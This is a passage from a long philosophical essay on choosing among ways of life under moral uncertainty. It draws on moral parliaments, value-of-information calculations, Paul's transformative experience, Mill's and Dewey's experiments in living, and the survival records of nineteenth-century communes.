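Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage that the parliament can choose compromises that would never maximise expected choiceworthiness. Suppose the families have equal credence in the two views, and the mixed arrangement scores only 4.5 on each. It then never has the highest expected choiceworthiness, whatever the exchange rate between the views. A parliament might still choose it, because each of the other arrangements is terrible on one of the views. However, a coin toss between equal sharing and private earnings is worth 5 on both views, so delegates on both sides would prefer it to the mixed arrangement.

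Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a related objection to Nash's formula. Many people who are unsure whether to give to poverty relief or animal welfare want to split their donation. The formula can favour splitting, but when it does, a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum scores just as highly. Few people who want to split would be as happy with the coin toss. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively favour a version of expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 draft. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

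Another problem is that the result can depend on whether people make decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters far more. If she makes both decisions together, the bargain is to kill nobody and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both views. If she makes them separately, she must toss a coin for each under the formula, so she might kill someone and give the money to the homeless, which is terrible on both views.

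Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny's options are the plans she can decide on now, and she can easily decide on both matters at once. This is a good answer for Jenny, but the families will face questions over the next fifty years that they can't anticipate. Newberry and Ord admit that voting has a similar problem. With three equally probable views, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer equal sharing to the mixed arrangement, two-thirds the mixed arrangement to private earnings, and two-thirds private earnings to equal sharing. Deciding everything in a single vote would avoid this, but nobody could work out how that vote would go.

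### How far a society resembles the parliament

Newberry and Ord call their approach the "state writ small" and concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. Rethink Priorities notes that bargaining describes groups more literally than individuals. Members of a group control some of its resources, but it is odd to suppose that a belief you think is only 10% likely to be true controls a tenth of what you do.

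If 120 of the families believe in Equality and 80 in Independence, they could divide the land in proportion and found two villages, which might trade with each other. Each family would live by its own values, which the 80 could not do in a single village that voted for equal sharing. But the shares of land would again reflect only how popular each view is, and the families, unlike imaginary delegates, would have to live with the result. Real voters would also notice after a few votes that the lottery is fake, whereas we can stipulate that the delegates never find out.

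Delegates also never change their minds, since each is certain of the view they represent. This certainty gives them a reason to want to find out who is right. Lloyd imagines that a person can pay an infallible oracle to say which moral view is true. Every delegate would expect the oracle to endorse their own view, so Equality's delegates would expect a score of 10 instead of the 7 they get from the mixed arrangement, and would give up anything less than 3 points for the answer. Independence's delegates would give up anything less than 4. The families have no oracle. Their closest substitute is to live under an arrangement for a few years, which might change what they care about.

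## Deciding whether to try a way of life you do not yet understand

By the families' scores, the mixed arrangement has an expected choiceworthiness of 6.6. If they knew for certain which moral view was true, they could pick the arrangement that scores 10 on it, so that knowledge would be worth 3.4 points to them. Living under equal sharing for a few years would teach them less than that and would use up those years. They should try it only if they expect to learn enough to justify spending the years that way.

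### What a trial is worth

Decision theorists value information by comparing how well you expect to do with it and without it. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Jonny, who can rent a beach stall for $10. He will sell $50 of ice cream if it is sunny and nothing if it rains. If sun and rain are equally likely, renting the stall earns him an average profit of $15. With a perfect forecast he would stay at home on a rainy day, which raises the average to $20, so he should pay up to $5 for the forecast. The forecast would be worth nothing to him if he were going to rent the stall whatever it said.

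The same calculation applies to Hannah and the commune. Suppose communal life is worth 10 to her if it suits her and −6 if it doesn't, that the two are equally likely, and that staying put is worth 0. If she joins for good without trying it, she can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. Now suppose a trial year is worth −1 to her in itself but reveals for certain whether the life suits her. She would stay if it did and go home if it didn't, so by trying it first she can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4, which is higher only because she can go home.

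A real trial year would be less reliable. Some people would make friends, work hard at being good members of the commune, and end up reporting that the life suits them when it doesn't. If this happens to 40% of those it doesn't suit, the trial is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−6) − 1 = 2.8. If it happens to a fraction f of them, the trial is worth 4 − 3f. If f is above two thirds, Hannah would do better to commit without a trial.

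People can also wrongly leave. Suppose that 20% of those whom the life would suit are so homesick in the first year that they leave. Together with the 40% who wrongly stay, this lowers the value of the trial to 1.8, which is worse than committing without one.

### Information about morality

MacAskill and colleagues apply this rule to moral questions. They count any argument, intuition or experience as moral information if it ought to change your credence in a fundamental moral claim. In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or campaigns against keeping hens in cages. Every $100 buys one year of healthy human life if spent on nets, or spares 3,800 hens life in a cage if spent on the campaigns. The head is 99% sure that sparing the hens has no moral value, and has a 1% credence that each hen spared is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy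 human life.

The nets are the better choice, because they are worth 100,000 years of healthy life and the campaigns are worth an expected 38,000. But if the hens do matter, which has a 1% chance, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years, or 3.7 million more than the nets. Knowing for certain whether the hens matter would therefore be worth 1% of 3.7 million, or 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to buy with nets.

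Nobody can obtain certainty about ethics, so MacAskill and colleagues also consider the value of learning what most philosophers think. If the majority is right about such questions 90% of the time, this information is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because the head would buy nets whatever the philosophers thought.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable further study would be by looking at how often past study changed your mind and how much your decisions improved. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that people who keep changing their minds may be overreacting to each new argument. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this happens, but reply that overconfidence and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

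Hannah's trial year gives her better evidence about herself than about justice. If she is happy in the commune, she has learned that she can live that way. She may also have learned something about fairness from eating every day with people who would otherwise be hungry. But her happiness is weak evidence about whether an idle neighbour deserves an equal share.

### Thinking harder before choosing

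Hannah could also learn something without leaving home. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study what people gain by working out their options and values in more detail, which they call value refinement. They imagine an arborist and a baker quarrelling over a rare orange. After some thought, the two realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. They had seen "divide the orange" as a single option, but it covered several divisions, including one that gave both what they wanted.

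Their main theorem concerns the option A that a person currently thinks best, with value U(A). On reflection, the person divides A into two versions with values u₁ and u₂. The probability that A would have turned out to be the first version is q. London and Mohseni prove that the person's best option after reflection has a higher expected value than U(A), given four assumptions:

1. U(A) equals the expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂. In other words, the person doesn't expect A to look better or worse on average after closer thought.
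2. There is some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ.
3. Both versions are possible, so q is neither 0 nor 1.
4. Reflection costs nothing.

The proof is that someone who chooses A without distinguishing its two versions gets an average of their values, which is lower than the value of the better version whenever the two differ. For example, joining the commune is worth 2 to Hannah before she knows about its kitchens. She then realises that she might have her own kitchen there, which would make joining worth 5, or have to eat in the common hall, which would make it worth −1. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 2, but she can now ask for the kitchen. This only helps if the choice is hers. If the commune assigns kitchens by lot, she understands the gamble better but can't improve it.

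London and Mohseni also consider what happens when reflection has a downside. If each round takes away the same amount of value and adds less than the one before, you should continue until the next round would add less than it takes away. For example, if three rounds would add 3, 1.5 and 0.5 points and each takes away 1, Hannah should stop after two.

London and Mohseni think their results favour value pluralism over the view that a single fixed measure should govern every choice. Suppose the families care about both security and freedom, and find equal sharing safer and private earnings freer. They might then notice that households could keep their earnings and still fill a shared granary. If this was both the safest and the freest arrangement, they would not have to trade one value against the other. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of revealing such an option, but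 only if the person already treats one as possible, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

This is a good reason to consult several values before giving any of them up, and it shows that hard choices need not paralyse pluralists. But it doesn't support the idea that many communities should live by different values, because one thoughtful family could do all of this refining on its own. London and Mohseni also set aside experiences that transform people's preferences. Their theorem is about clarifying commitments you already have, whereas a few years in a commune might give Hannah new ones.

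### Paul's challenge

The sums for the trial year work only if Hannah can put a value on a life she has never led. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) argues that we can't do this for some of our biggest decisions. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but they can't explain why to a human. You can't compare what the two lives are like, because you know only one of them. Your friends' advice is also suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

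Paul's challenge has two parts. The first is that some experiences are epistemically transformative, which means you can learn what they are like only by having them. Paul's example is durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. If you have never tasted it, you can't choose between durian and pineapple for breakfast by asking which taste you prefer. In decision theory terms, the value of eating durian is undefined for you, so you can't calculate which fruit is the better choice.

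Some experiences are also personally transformative, meaning that they change what you care about. Paul imagines someone who loves being child-free, and supposes that all the research shows people like this become far happier once they have children. If this person wants to maximise their well-being, they should apparently replace their current self with one whose values they don't share.

When an experience is transformative in both ways, you don't know beforehand what it will be like or what you will value afterwards. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child, but joining a commune for life could also qualify. Sobel thought that even an ideal adviser could not compare some lives without living them. Paul argues that ordinary people, who have no such adviser, face the same difficulty whenever they make a transformative choice.

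Paul's solution is that you can choose the new life because you want to discover who you will become, though not because it will be better for you. On this view, Hannah could rationally join the commune if she values finding out how it would change her, whether or not she ends up liking it.

Few philosophers have accepted this proposal. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reviews the main objections. One is that if the value of discovery lies in how discovery feels, Hannah can't know that value beforehand either, and if it lies elsewhere, the unknown feel of communal life might outweigh it. The proposal also doesn't help someone choosing between two unfamiliar lives, since both offer discoveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds that wanting to see what happens seems a poor reason to have a child or marry someone, because it leaves out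 the other person. The same objection applies to a parent who takes four children to a commune out of curiosity.

Agnes Callard offers an alternative better suited to a trial. In her view, people can act on a vague, provisional understanding of something they hope to appreciate later, as a beginner does when learning about wine. Hannah may not know what communal fellowship is like, but after a few shared harvests she might sense something in it worth learning to value.

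### Asking people who have done it

Other philosophers think that ordinary decision theory can meet the challenge. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes treating your unknown utilities like any other uncertain fact about the world. You can be unsure whether you will like Vegemite, just as you can be unsure whether a coin will land heads. You don't need to know what Vegemite tastes like to have a credence of 0.7 that you will like it. We can understand the 10, the −6 and the even odds in Hannah's calculation this way.

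You can base your credences on other people's experience. If 70% of a large random sample of people like you are glad to be parents, you might reasonably be 70% confident that you would be too. Paul objects that this choice isn't authentic, because you are following statistics about strangers instead of judging the life from your own point of view. Pettigrew replies that you consult strangers only to find out about yourself, and that you would stop relying on them if you learned that they differed from you in everything else they valued. This seems a good reply, and it describes what sensible people do when they ask their friends about having children.

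Vague testimony can also be enough. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, but nobody can describe what they saw. It can still be rational to look inside. You also don't need to know much about a new life if your present one is bad enough. A family facing starvation can reasonably join the commune without first imagining what daily life there would be like.

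The harder problem is knowing which people to ask. Sarah Moss points out that even if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, the figure might be only 10% among those who decline an epidural. You can't assume your own chance is 50% until you have ruled out belonging to a group like that. Similarly, perhaps half of the commune's recruits are happy there, but hardly any of those who grew up in trading families are. Hannah may not know which of her traits matter, and this is harder to guess when an experience changes people deeply.

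Evidence about how well people predict their own reactions is mixed. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That is a reason not to treat transformative choices as a special case, though people could be equally bad at both kinds of forecast. Villiger also reports that people with serious illnesses consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people imagine their own would be if they were that ill. Either the healthy people imagine it wrongly or the ill have adjusted to their condition, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

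### Weighing present and future selves

Even perfect predictions would leave the second part of Paul's challenge. Hannah might know that she values independence now and that after five years in the commune she would value fellowship more. Pettigrew proposes giving each of her past, present and future selves a weight, multiplying that self's utility for the outcome by the weight, and adding up the results:

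U = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + βₙuₙ

Suppose that only two selves count and their weights add up to 1. If Hannah joins, her present self values that life at 2 and her later self values it at 9. If she stays, both selves value that life at 6. With equal weights, joining scores 5.5 and staying scores 6, so she should stay. If her later self has more than 4/7 of the weight, she should join.

Pettigrew admits that the formula does little more than state the problem precisely, because somebody still has to set the weights. Giving less weight to selves who are very unlike your present one seems right in some cases but not others. A left-wing voter need not vote to please the right-wing pensioner they may become, but someone who refuses to adopt a child only because they don't yet have a parent's values seems to be making a mistake. Hannah can't solve the problem by asking which values she would like to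 have, because the commune would probably change that answer too.

Paul objected in 2022 that the method treats your future selves like other people whose votes you have to count. The method also needs a common scale for different selves, much as maximising expected choiceworthiness needs one for different moral views. Some people would go further and deny that the later self is them. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing, so the later self's satisfaction gives him no reason to accept the change.

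Pettigrew measures utilities by comparing sure outcomes with lotteries, as the families did when they scored their arrangements. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that risk is part of what makes some experiences valuable. Mountaineers, for example, would not get the same thing from a climb without risk. If the chance of failure is part of what makes founding a settlement worthwhile, offering the founders guaranteed success changes what they are valuing. This objection is fair for pioneers, but it matters less for a family that just wants enough to eat.

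### When she would always prefer the other life

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* presents a case from Bykvist (2007) in which someone is considering marriage. If they marry, they will adopt such high ideals of marriage that they will wish they were single. If they stay single, they will be less demanding and wish they were married. The table applies Bykvist's example to Hannah. Positive numbers mean she likes a life as a whole, and negative numbers mean she dislikes it.

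| Life Hannah leads | Her feeling about the commune | Her feeling about a private farm |
|---|---|---|
| Commune | −2 | 0 |
| Private farm | 8 | 6 |

In the commune, Hannah would be disappointed in her neighbours and would rather be on the farm. On the farm, she would be content but would think the commune even better. If the preferences she ends up with decide which life is better, then whichever she chooses is the worse one, so she can't use those preferences to choose. Adding up each column doesn't help either, because both lives total 6.

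Bykvist's solution is to compare how Hannah would feel about each life while living it, and to ignore how she would feel about a life she isn't leading. The commune gets −2 and the farm gets 6, so the farm is better for her, even though she would spend her evenings there thinking fondly of the commune. Bykvist had already reached this conclusion about prudent choice in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). The same rule covers the opposite case, in which a philosopher can move to Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden and will prefer whichever life they choose. They should choose the life they would like more while living it.

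The rule is convincing for Hannah, who would dislike one life and like the other. When she would like both, she has to compare how strongly two possible versions of herself would feel. Bykvist thinks we can do this because we already make such comparisons between people. A more serious difficulty is that people have ideals they want to keep. An honest man may not want to become a contented liar, however much the liar would enjoy his life. Bykvist limits the rule to equally worthwhile lives, which would exclude the liar's life if honesty is worth more. But then the families can use the rule only after ranking the lives by worth, which they were unable to do.

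### Trials that cannot be undone

A vampire cannot become human again, so nobody can try being one for a year. People can leave most ways of life, but they may lose a lot by leaving. Suppose that if Hannah leaves the commune, it keeps whatever she brought with her. If a trial would show her for certain whether the life suits her, but she would lose 4 by leaving, the trial is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) − 1 = 2, the same as committing without a trial. If she would lose more than 6 by leaving, she would stay even if the life didn't suit her. The trial is then worth only 1, which is 1 less than committing without a trial, because what she learns wouldn't change her decision.

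When a choice can't be reversed, it is worth learning more before making it. Suppose that Hannah can only join for life, but can first visit as a guest, which reduces the value of her outcome by 1. As before, 40% of those the life doesn't suit wrongly conclude that it does. Visiting first then has an expected value of 2.8, which is 0.8 more than joining without a visit. If joining by mistake had a value of −12 instead of −6, joining without a visit would have an expected value of −1, so she should stay at home unless she can visit. With a visit, she can expect 5 − 2.4 − 1 = 1.6. The visit is no more accurate than before, but it now gives her 1.6 more than her best alternative, which is twice the earlier gain.

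Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul, thought people cannot make them rationally but can make them reasonably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she advised approaching them in reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Hannah could work one harvest at the commune, then stay for a winter, and only then sell her farm. This seems the best practical advice in the debate, because it limits the loss at each step and doesn't require her to know in advance what the whole life is like.

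But small steps can change her too. After the harvest she may want to stay for the winter, and after the winter she may want to sell the farm, which she would have refused to do when she first arrived. At every step she follows the preferences she has at the time. She is still free to leave, but her preferences are now somewhat different from those she had when she wanted to keep that option open. Going back to the farm would not undo her experience of living another way.

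Children in the settlement could not try the new way of life gradually. Parents of deaf children often have to decide about a cochlear implant before the child is three, and so choose between two very different lives for someone who can't yet compare them. The families would be making a similar choice for their children if they tried equal sharing for fifteen years. The adults could go back to private earnings afterwards, but a child born in the first year would already have grown up under equal sharing.

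## Running a trial of a way of life and judging the result

Suppose the families try equal sharing for fifteen years. The trial can teach them something about values only if their belief in equal sharing leads them to expect some results and not others. They might expect that nobody will go hungry after a bad harvest, that people will keep working even though the fund would feed them if they stopped, and that after a few years everyone will still think the arrangement fair. Anyone can check the first two. The third is about the families' own judgement, and it is harder to know what to conclude if it turns out to be wrong.

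### Mill's argument in *On Liberty*

Mill argued that a society learns more if it lets different opinions compete, because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths. He thought the same reasons apply to ways of life, and wanted people to test the worth of each one in practice through experiments in living.

Mill expected experiments in living to show which new practices were fit to become customs, though he thought few people would come up with anything better than what everyone already did. He also expected them to show what suits a particular person. He compared lives with boots, which fit only if the maker has measured your feet or you have a whole warehouse to choose from. A way of life that keeps one person's faculties in good order may crush someone else's.

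In the chapter, Mill writes much more about why people should be free to experiment than about how they should interpret the result. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats Mill's own upbringing as an experiment that tested the view of the good he was raised on, and his breakdown at 20 as evidence against that view.

### Mill's breakdown as a test of Bentham

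Mill's father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in amount but not in rank. The upbringing also relied on the theory that we love or hate things because we have come to associate them with pleasure or pain. A good education should therefore attach pleasure to whatever benefits humanity, mainly through praise, blame, reward and punishment. A child trained this way should grow up to find lasting happiness in working for the general good.

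For several years after he first read Bentham in the winter of 1821, Mill wanted to reform the world, and he congratulated himself on having chosen an aim that he could always advance and never exhaust. In the autumn of 1826, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once. He recalls in his *Autobiography* that the answer was no, and that he seemed to have nothing left to live for. He kept working out of habit, and doubted that he could bear to live like this for more than a year. He still believed that caring about other people was the surest source of happiness, but this belief did not make him care about them.

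Within six months Mill happened to read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, who as a boy had promised his family that he would take his dead father's place. Mill wept, and was relieved to find that he could still feel something. He slowly began to enjoy ordinary pleasures again, with some relapses. In 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a quiet happiness that did not depend on having wrongs to fight.

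Anderson argues that this counted against Bentham for three reasons. Bentham's theory predicted that Mill would be happy, and he was not. The theory also offered him no remedy, as Schliesser (2024) notes in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Finally, a rival view explained both the breakdown and the recovery. It held that some pleasures are higher than others because they involve recognising that something is beautiful or noble, and that people have to cultivate the feelings that make this possible. Anderson's "crucial test" for a view of the good is whether it gives people a way of understanding themselves that they find compelling and that explains what went wrong and what put it right.

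The third part matters most, because a Benthamite could easily explain away one unhappy winter. Mill himself blamed his teachers' methods. They had attached pleasure to good causes artificially, and had also taught him to analyse everything, which tends to dissolve associations that have no natural basis. A Benthamite could accept all of this and teach the next child differently, with more poetry. Mill never stopped believing that happiness is the test of all rules of conduct. He concluded only that people must aim at something else to become happy, and that they should cultivate their feelings as well as their intellect. His experience is therefore fairly good evidence against a theory about how to make people happy, but much weaker evidence against the claim that only happiness matters.

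Mill's crisis is also a single case, and we know about it mainly from his own account. He admitted that he had been in the kind of dull mood anyone can fall into. Kinzer's *J.S. Mill Revisited* (2007) lists the causes and nature of the crisis among the controversial questions about his life. *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* says that he wrote a draft of his account in 1853–54, more than 25 years after the events, and later cut emotional passages about his father.

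### Dewey's method

The American philosopher John Dewey turned this way of learning into a general method. He thought that a value judgement is a hypothesis about what will happen if we act on it and whether we will value the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sums up the hypothesis as "try it, you'll like it". Testing one goes roughly as follows:

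1. Something interrupts your usual way of acting.
2. You work out what the problem is.
3. You imagine several solutions, including what each would cost and how you would feel about the consequences.
4. You act on the most promising one.
5. If you don't value the results as you expected to, you revise your judgement, your description of the problem, or both.

For example, a woman who loves ice cream notices that it gives her stomach aches and learns she can't digest lactose. She could give up ice cream, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. If she tries the lactose-free ice cream and likes it just as much, she has solved the problem, and what she wants has changed too. If it also makes her ill, she may have misunderstood the problem and need to reconsider it, as a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis when a treatment fails.

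Fuerstein's *Democratic Experiments* explains that Dewey wanted people to judge a value fully aware of what achieving it involves, what means it requires, and how both affect everything else they care about. Suppose the families manage to share everything equally, but only by having a clerk inspect every barn. The inspections are then part of the result to be judged, along with the equal shares.

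On Dewey's view, argument alone can make a hypothesis about what is valuable plausible enough to try, but it can't prove it. Even a well-tested judgement remains provisional, because circumstances change and nobody knows how the untried alternatives would have turned out.

Philip Kitcher has a similar theory of moral progress. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes ethics as a social technology that early humans developed because they cared too little about one another's needs to live together peacefully. A moral code makes progress by solving such problems better than the code before it, so people can recognise progress without knowing what a perfect code would be. This is convincing when a new rule ends a feud, but less so when people disagree about what the problem is. If the settlement ends its quarrels over the harvest by letting the oldest men decide, the oldest men will think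 the problem is solved, but everyone else may think the rule has created a new problem.

### What emancipation tested

Anderson later applied Dewey's method to the abolition of slavery. According to Fuerstein's summary, people had assumed that freed slaves would not work beyond what they needed to survive, and that this would threaten the whole economy. After emancipation, economic incentives proved enough to keep people productive. As industry grew, prosperity also came to depend less on the kind of farm work slaves had done.

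This was partly a test of a moral view, because the prediction relied on the belief that black people were naturally lazy and wanted little beyond subsistence. Some abolitionists also expected disaster. In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson says that the French philosopher Condorcet wanted to free slaves over decades because he feared that the economy would collapse and slaveholders would lose their fortunes. She concludes that he was biased, because he demanded equal rights for women immediately even though he admitted that slaves were also being denied their rights.

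In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as experiments in free labour. Freed people helped decide what freedom would mean by fighting over the terms of their work. In all three countries, they ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them.

Slavery would have been just as wrong if free labour had been less productive. If every freed family had chosen to grow its own food and let the plantations fail, that would have been no reason to enslave them again. The experiments did not by themselves establish a right to freedom, but they did refute an excuse for slavery, which mattered because people who defend oppression usually rely on some such excuse.

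### What suits one person and what is right

Hannah would learn more from her year in the commune about what suits her than about what is fair. Rio Popper and Kaarel Hänni (2023) separate these two kinds of question in *Moral Experiments*. They think experiments in living mostly answer the first kind, such as whether people like you are happier in a certain profession. In a moral experiment, by contrast, you do something partly to find out whether it is wrong.

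In Popper and Hänni's example, Alice asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You would normally lie, but this time you tell her the truth. Exactly as you predicted, she is a little hurt, thanks you and changes clothes. You may still come to think that you should tell the truth more often. Since you were right about all the facts, only your moral belief has changed. The evidence for the new belief is your intuition about what you did, and they admit that such intuitions are messy and may be biased.

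You could instead imagine telling Alice the truth, but people don't always do what they imagine they would. Popper and Hänni describe a 2018 study in which people could let five mice receive an electric shock or redirect it to a single mouse. People who believed the mice were real were more likely to redirect the shock than people who only imagined the choice. We can't tell from this which group judged better.

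A moral experiment may make other people suffer, a risk that Hannah's trial year may not carry. If you do something to find out whether it is wrong, there must be a real chance that it is. Popper and Hänni think this risk is often worth taking, and would punish moral pioneers relatively lightly in new fields such as gene editing and artificial intelligence. That seems too lenient when the people they might wrong have not agreed to take part. For example, the families can try eating together to find out whether they like it, but they should not let an idle neighbour starve to find out whether that feels wrong.

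### How people misjudge their own trials

Even people who report honestly on a trial can be wrong about how it went. They may have adaptive preferences, formed by adjusting to their circumstances. Mill described people so used to custom that "it does not occur to them to have any inclination" for anything else. Their contentment is poor evidence that their customs are good. But people also change their preferences when they learn something, and this can look like adaptation. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, opposition to integrated schools faded over many years. Fuerstein thinks living under the new rules helped people recognise black Americans' rights, but a segregationist could reply that people merely got used to integration.

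One way to tell the difference is to look at what people do when they have an alternative. Anderson points out in the podcast that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. This counts against the many volumes in which slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Staying is weaker evidence than leaving, since people may stay only because they can't afford to go or have never seen anything else. The families could send every eighteen-year-old to a market town for a year, with enough money to remain there, and see who comes back.

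People may also convince themselves that a sacrifice was worth it. If Hannah sold her farm and fell out with her brother to join the commune, she can't call joining a mistake without admitting that she lost both for nothing. We should suspect this if the members who gave up the most also praise the commune the most, or if Hannah finds a new reason for staying whenever an expected benefit fails to appear. It would help if she had written down her expectations before she joined. The families could also ask people who gave up little, such as hired workers, and people who have left. Those who left also have a decision to justify, so their complaints are most credible when current members share them.

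Outsiders, who have made no such sacrifice, may see the failure first. Mill strongly disliked pressure to conform, so it is not obvious that he can let them say so. *When experiments in living go awry* argues that he can consistently allow harsh judgements of a way of life, but that this is surprisingly difficult to show.

Results from volunteers are also misleading, because volunteers differ from everyone else. Suppose 30 of the 200 families volunteer for equal sharing and 27 of them flourish. That 90% success rate shows only that the arrangement suits at least 27 of the 200 families, or 13.5%. The other 170 may have stayed out because they knew they would hate it. The families could learn more by looking separately at people who live under the arrangement but never chose it, such as the volunteers' children.

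A failure among volunteers is more informative than a success, since reluctant people would probably have done even worse. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson concludes from the repeated failure of communes that communal life suits only a few people, and that most prefer a smaller household once they can afford one. But a commune can also fail for reasons that have little to do with its values. Anderson mentions the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's explanation that hippie communes collapsed because nobody could work out who had to do the dishes, a problem that a rota might have solved for some of them.

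The people who judge a trial are sometimes not the ones it harms, and sometimes they judge it too early. Mill's breakdown followed an upbringing that his father had designed. Anyone who had examined the young Mill in 1825, before the breakdown, would have found him busy, useful and sure of a happy life, and would have called the experiment a success. To catch harms that appear late, the families could agree to review equal sharing after thirty years as well as after five, and to question the grown children without their parents present.

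When a practice harms people with little power, Anderson doubts that asking the powerful to think harder will help. She compares moral inquiry with medicine, where researchers use double-blind trials because they know that wishful thinking distorts their judgement. The equivalent in moral inquiry is to ensure that the people harmed can hold the powerful to account and disrupt business as usual. Slaves who broke tools or walked off the plantation were in effect rejecting the rules that their owners called acceptable. James wanted to judge social experiments by the outcry they caused, but the people harmed may be too frightened to complain.

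People often excuse a failed trial by saying it wasn't done properly, and sometimes they are right. Robert Owen, a British manufacturer and later a socialist, housed, schooled and employed the workers of New Lanark on principles close to Bentham's. He called his father-in-law's earlier attempt "very partial". Schliesser takes Owen to mean that his father-in-law controlled too little of the workers' surroundings, and notes that Owen also criticised him for leaving much of the supervision to others. Owen thought his own experiment proved his principles valid for everyone everywhere. But he never published his data, and he had a financial interest in the village, which made him rich.

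This excuse can save any principle, because every trial leaves something out. The families should agree beforehand on what a proper trial requires, such as five years in which nobody keeps a private store of grain. They can also check whether things went better in the years when people followed the rules more closely. If equal sharing works only when everyone is wholehearted about it, that is a serious drawback, because most settlements have some half-hearted members.

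### Judging results by values you already hold

All these checks assume that the families can tell a good result from a bad one. But they can judge results only by the values they already hold, and ranking the arrangements in advance had the same problem. Critics of Dewey have long objected that a trial can therefore test only the means to our ends, not the ends themselves.

Dewey conceded part of this. He thought people have to rely, at any given moment, on some things they simply hold dear. But they don't have to rely on the same things forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a ditch. She could cross it on a log, but the log is narrow, her balance is poor and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side, so she decides she would rather not go to the lake. She had treated the lake as a fixed end and looked only for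 a way to reach it, but what she learned about crossing the ditch made her give up that end.

A critic will reply that she gave it up only because she already wanted to avoid injury. Dewey answered that she could question that desire too on another occasion. He also denied that our existing priorities settle what we should choose. For example, someone who usually buys cheap, durable suits may need one for job interviews, and then has to decide again how much style matters. They may care more about style afterwards.

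The same could happen to the families. They might start out caring more about security than freedom, then come to care more about freedom after five secure years of having a clerk inspect their barns. They would then judge the next five years by their new priorities. This is a realistic account of how people change their minds, and it answers the objection that trials can never affect our ends. But trials don't guarantee that people who start with different values will come to agree. After the same inspections, one family may conclude that equality requires giving up too much freedom, while another concludes that it should raise more generous children, who would not need inspecting. Both have revised their values, and Dewey's method gives us no way to decide which of them has learned the right lesson.

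In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know that the abolition of slavery was a case of moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. She proposes looking at how people's beliefs changed, and especially at whether the process corrected for the biases of the powerful. This is less circular than it may seem, because slaveholders could accept that self-interest distorts people's judgement without accepting that slaves were their equals. They also claimed that their slaves were content, and slaves' escapes are evidence against that claim whatever anyone thinks about rights.

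But Anderson also holds that moral principles are ones that everybody could accept together. A slaveholder who thinks that slaves' acceptance doesn't matter will reject this, and no experiment can prove them wrong. The families may face a milder version of this problem. If someone supports equal sharing because they expect nobody to shirk, the neighbours can check that prediction. But fifteen harvests may not change the mind of someone who thinks equal sharing is right even if everybody shirks.

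## What communes and kibbutzim show about testing values in practice

Hundreds of groups have already shared their harvests, as the 200 families would. The best records come from American communes of the nineteenth century and from the Israeli kibbutzim, which began as collective farms and pooled their members' income for most of the twentieth century. Researchers know how long many of these communities lasted, who left them and what the members said they believed, but it is much harder to judge from those facts whether sharing is a good way to live.

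### How long communes last

A commune works only if members do their share even when they could get away with less. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, demanding rules help ensure that they do. Someone who gives up alcohol and hands over their savings shows the others that they are committed, because a person who only wanted free meals would join a less demanding group. Communes with stricter rules should therefore attract fewer idlers and last longer.

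Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this prediction on 83 US communes from the nineteenth century. They used historical records to work out what each commune demanded of its members, such as wearing a uniform, giving up alcohol, surrendering possessions or limiting contact with outsiders, and compared these demands with how long the commune survived. The more demanding communes lasted longer, but only among the religious ones. In an earlier sample of 200 communes, Sosis had found that religious communes were two to four times more likely than secular ones to survive each year.

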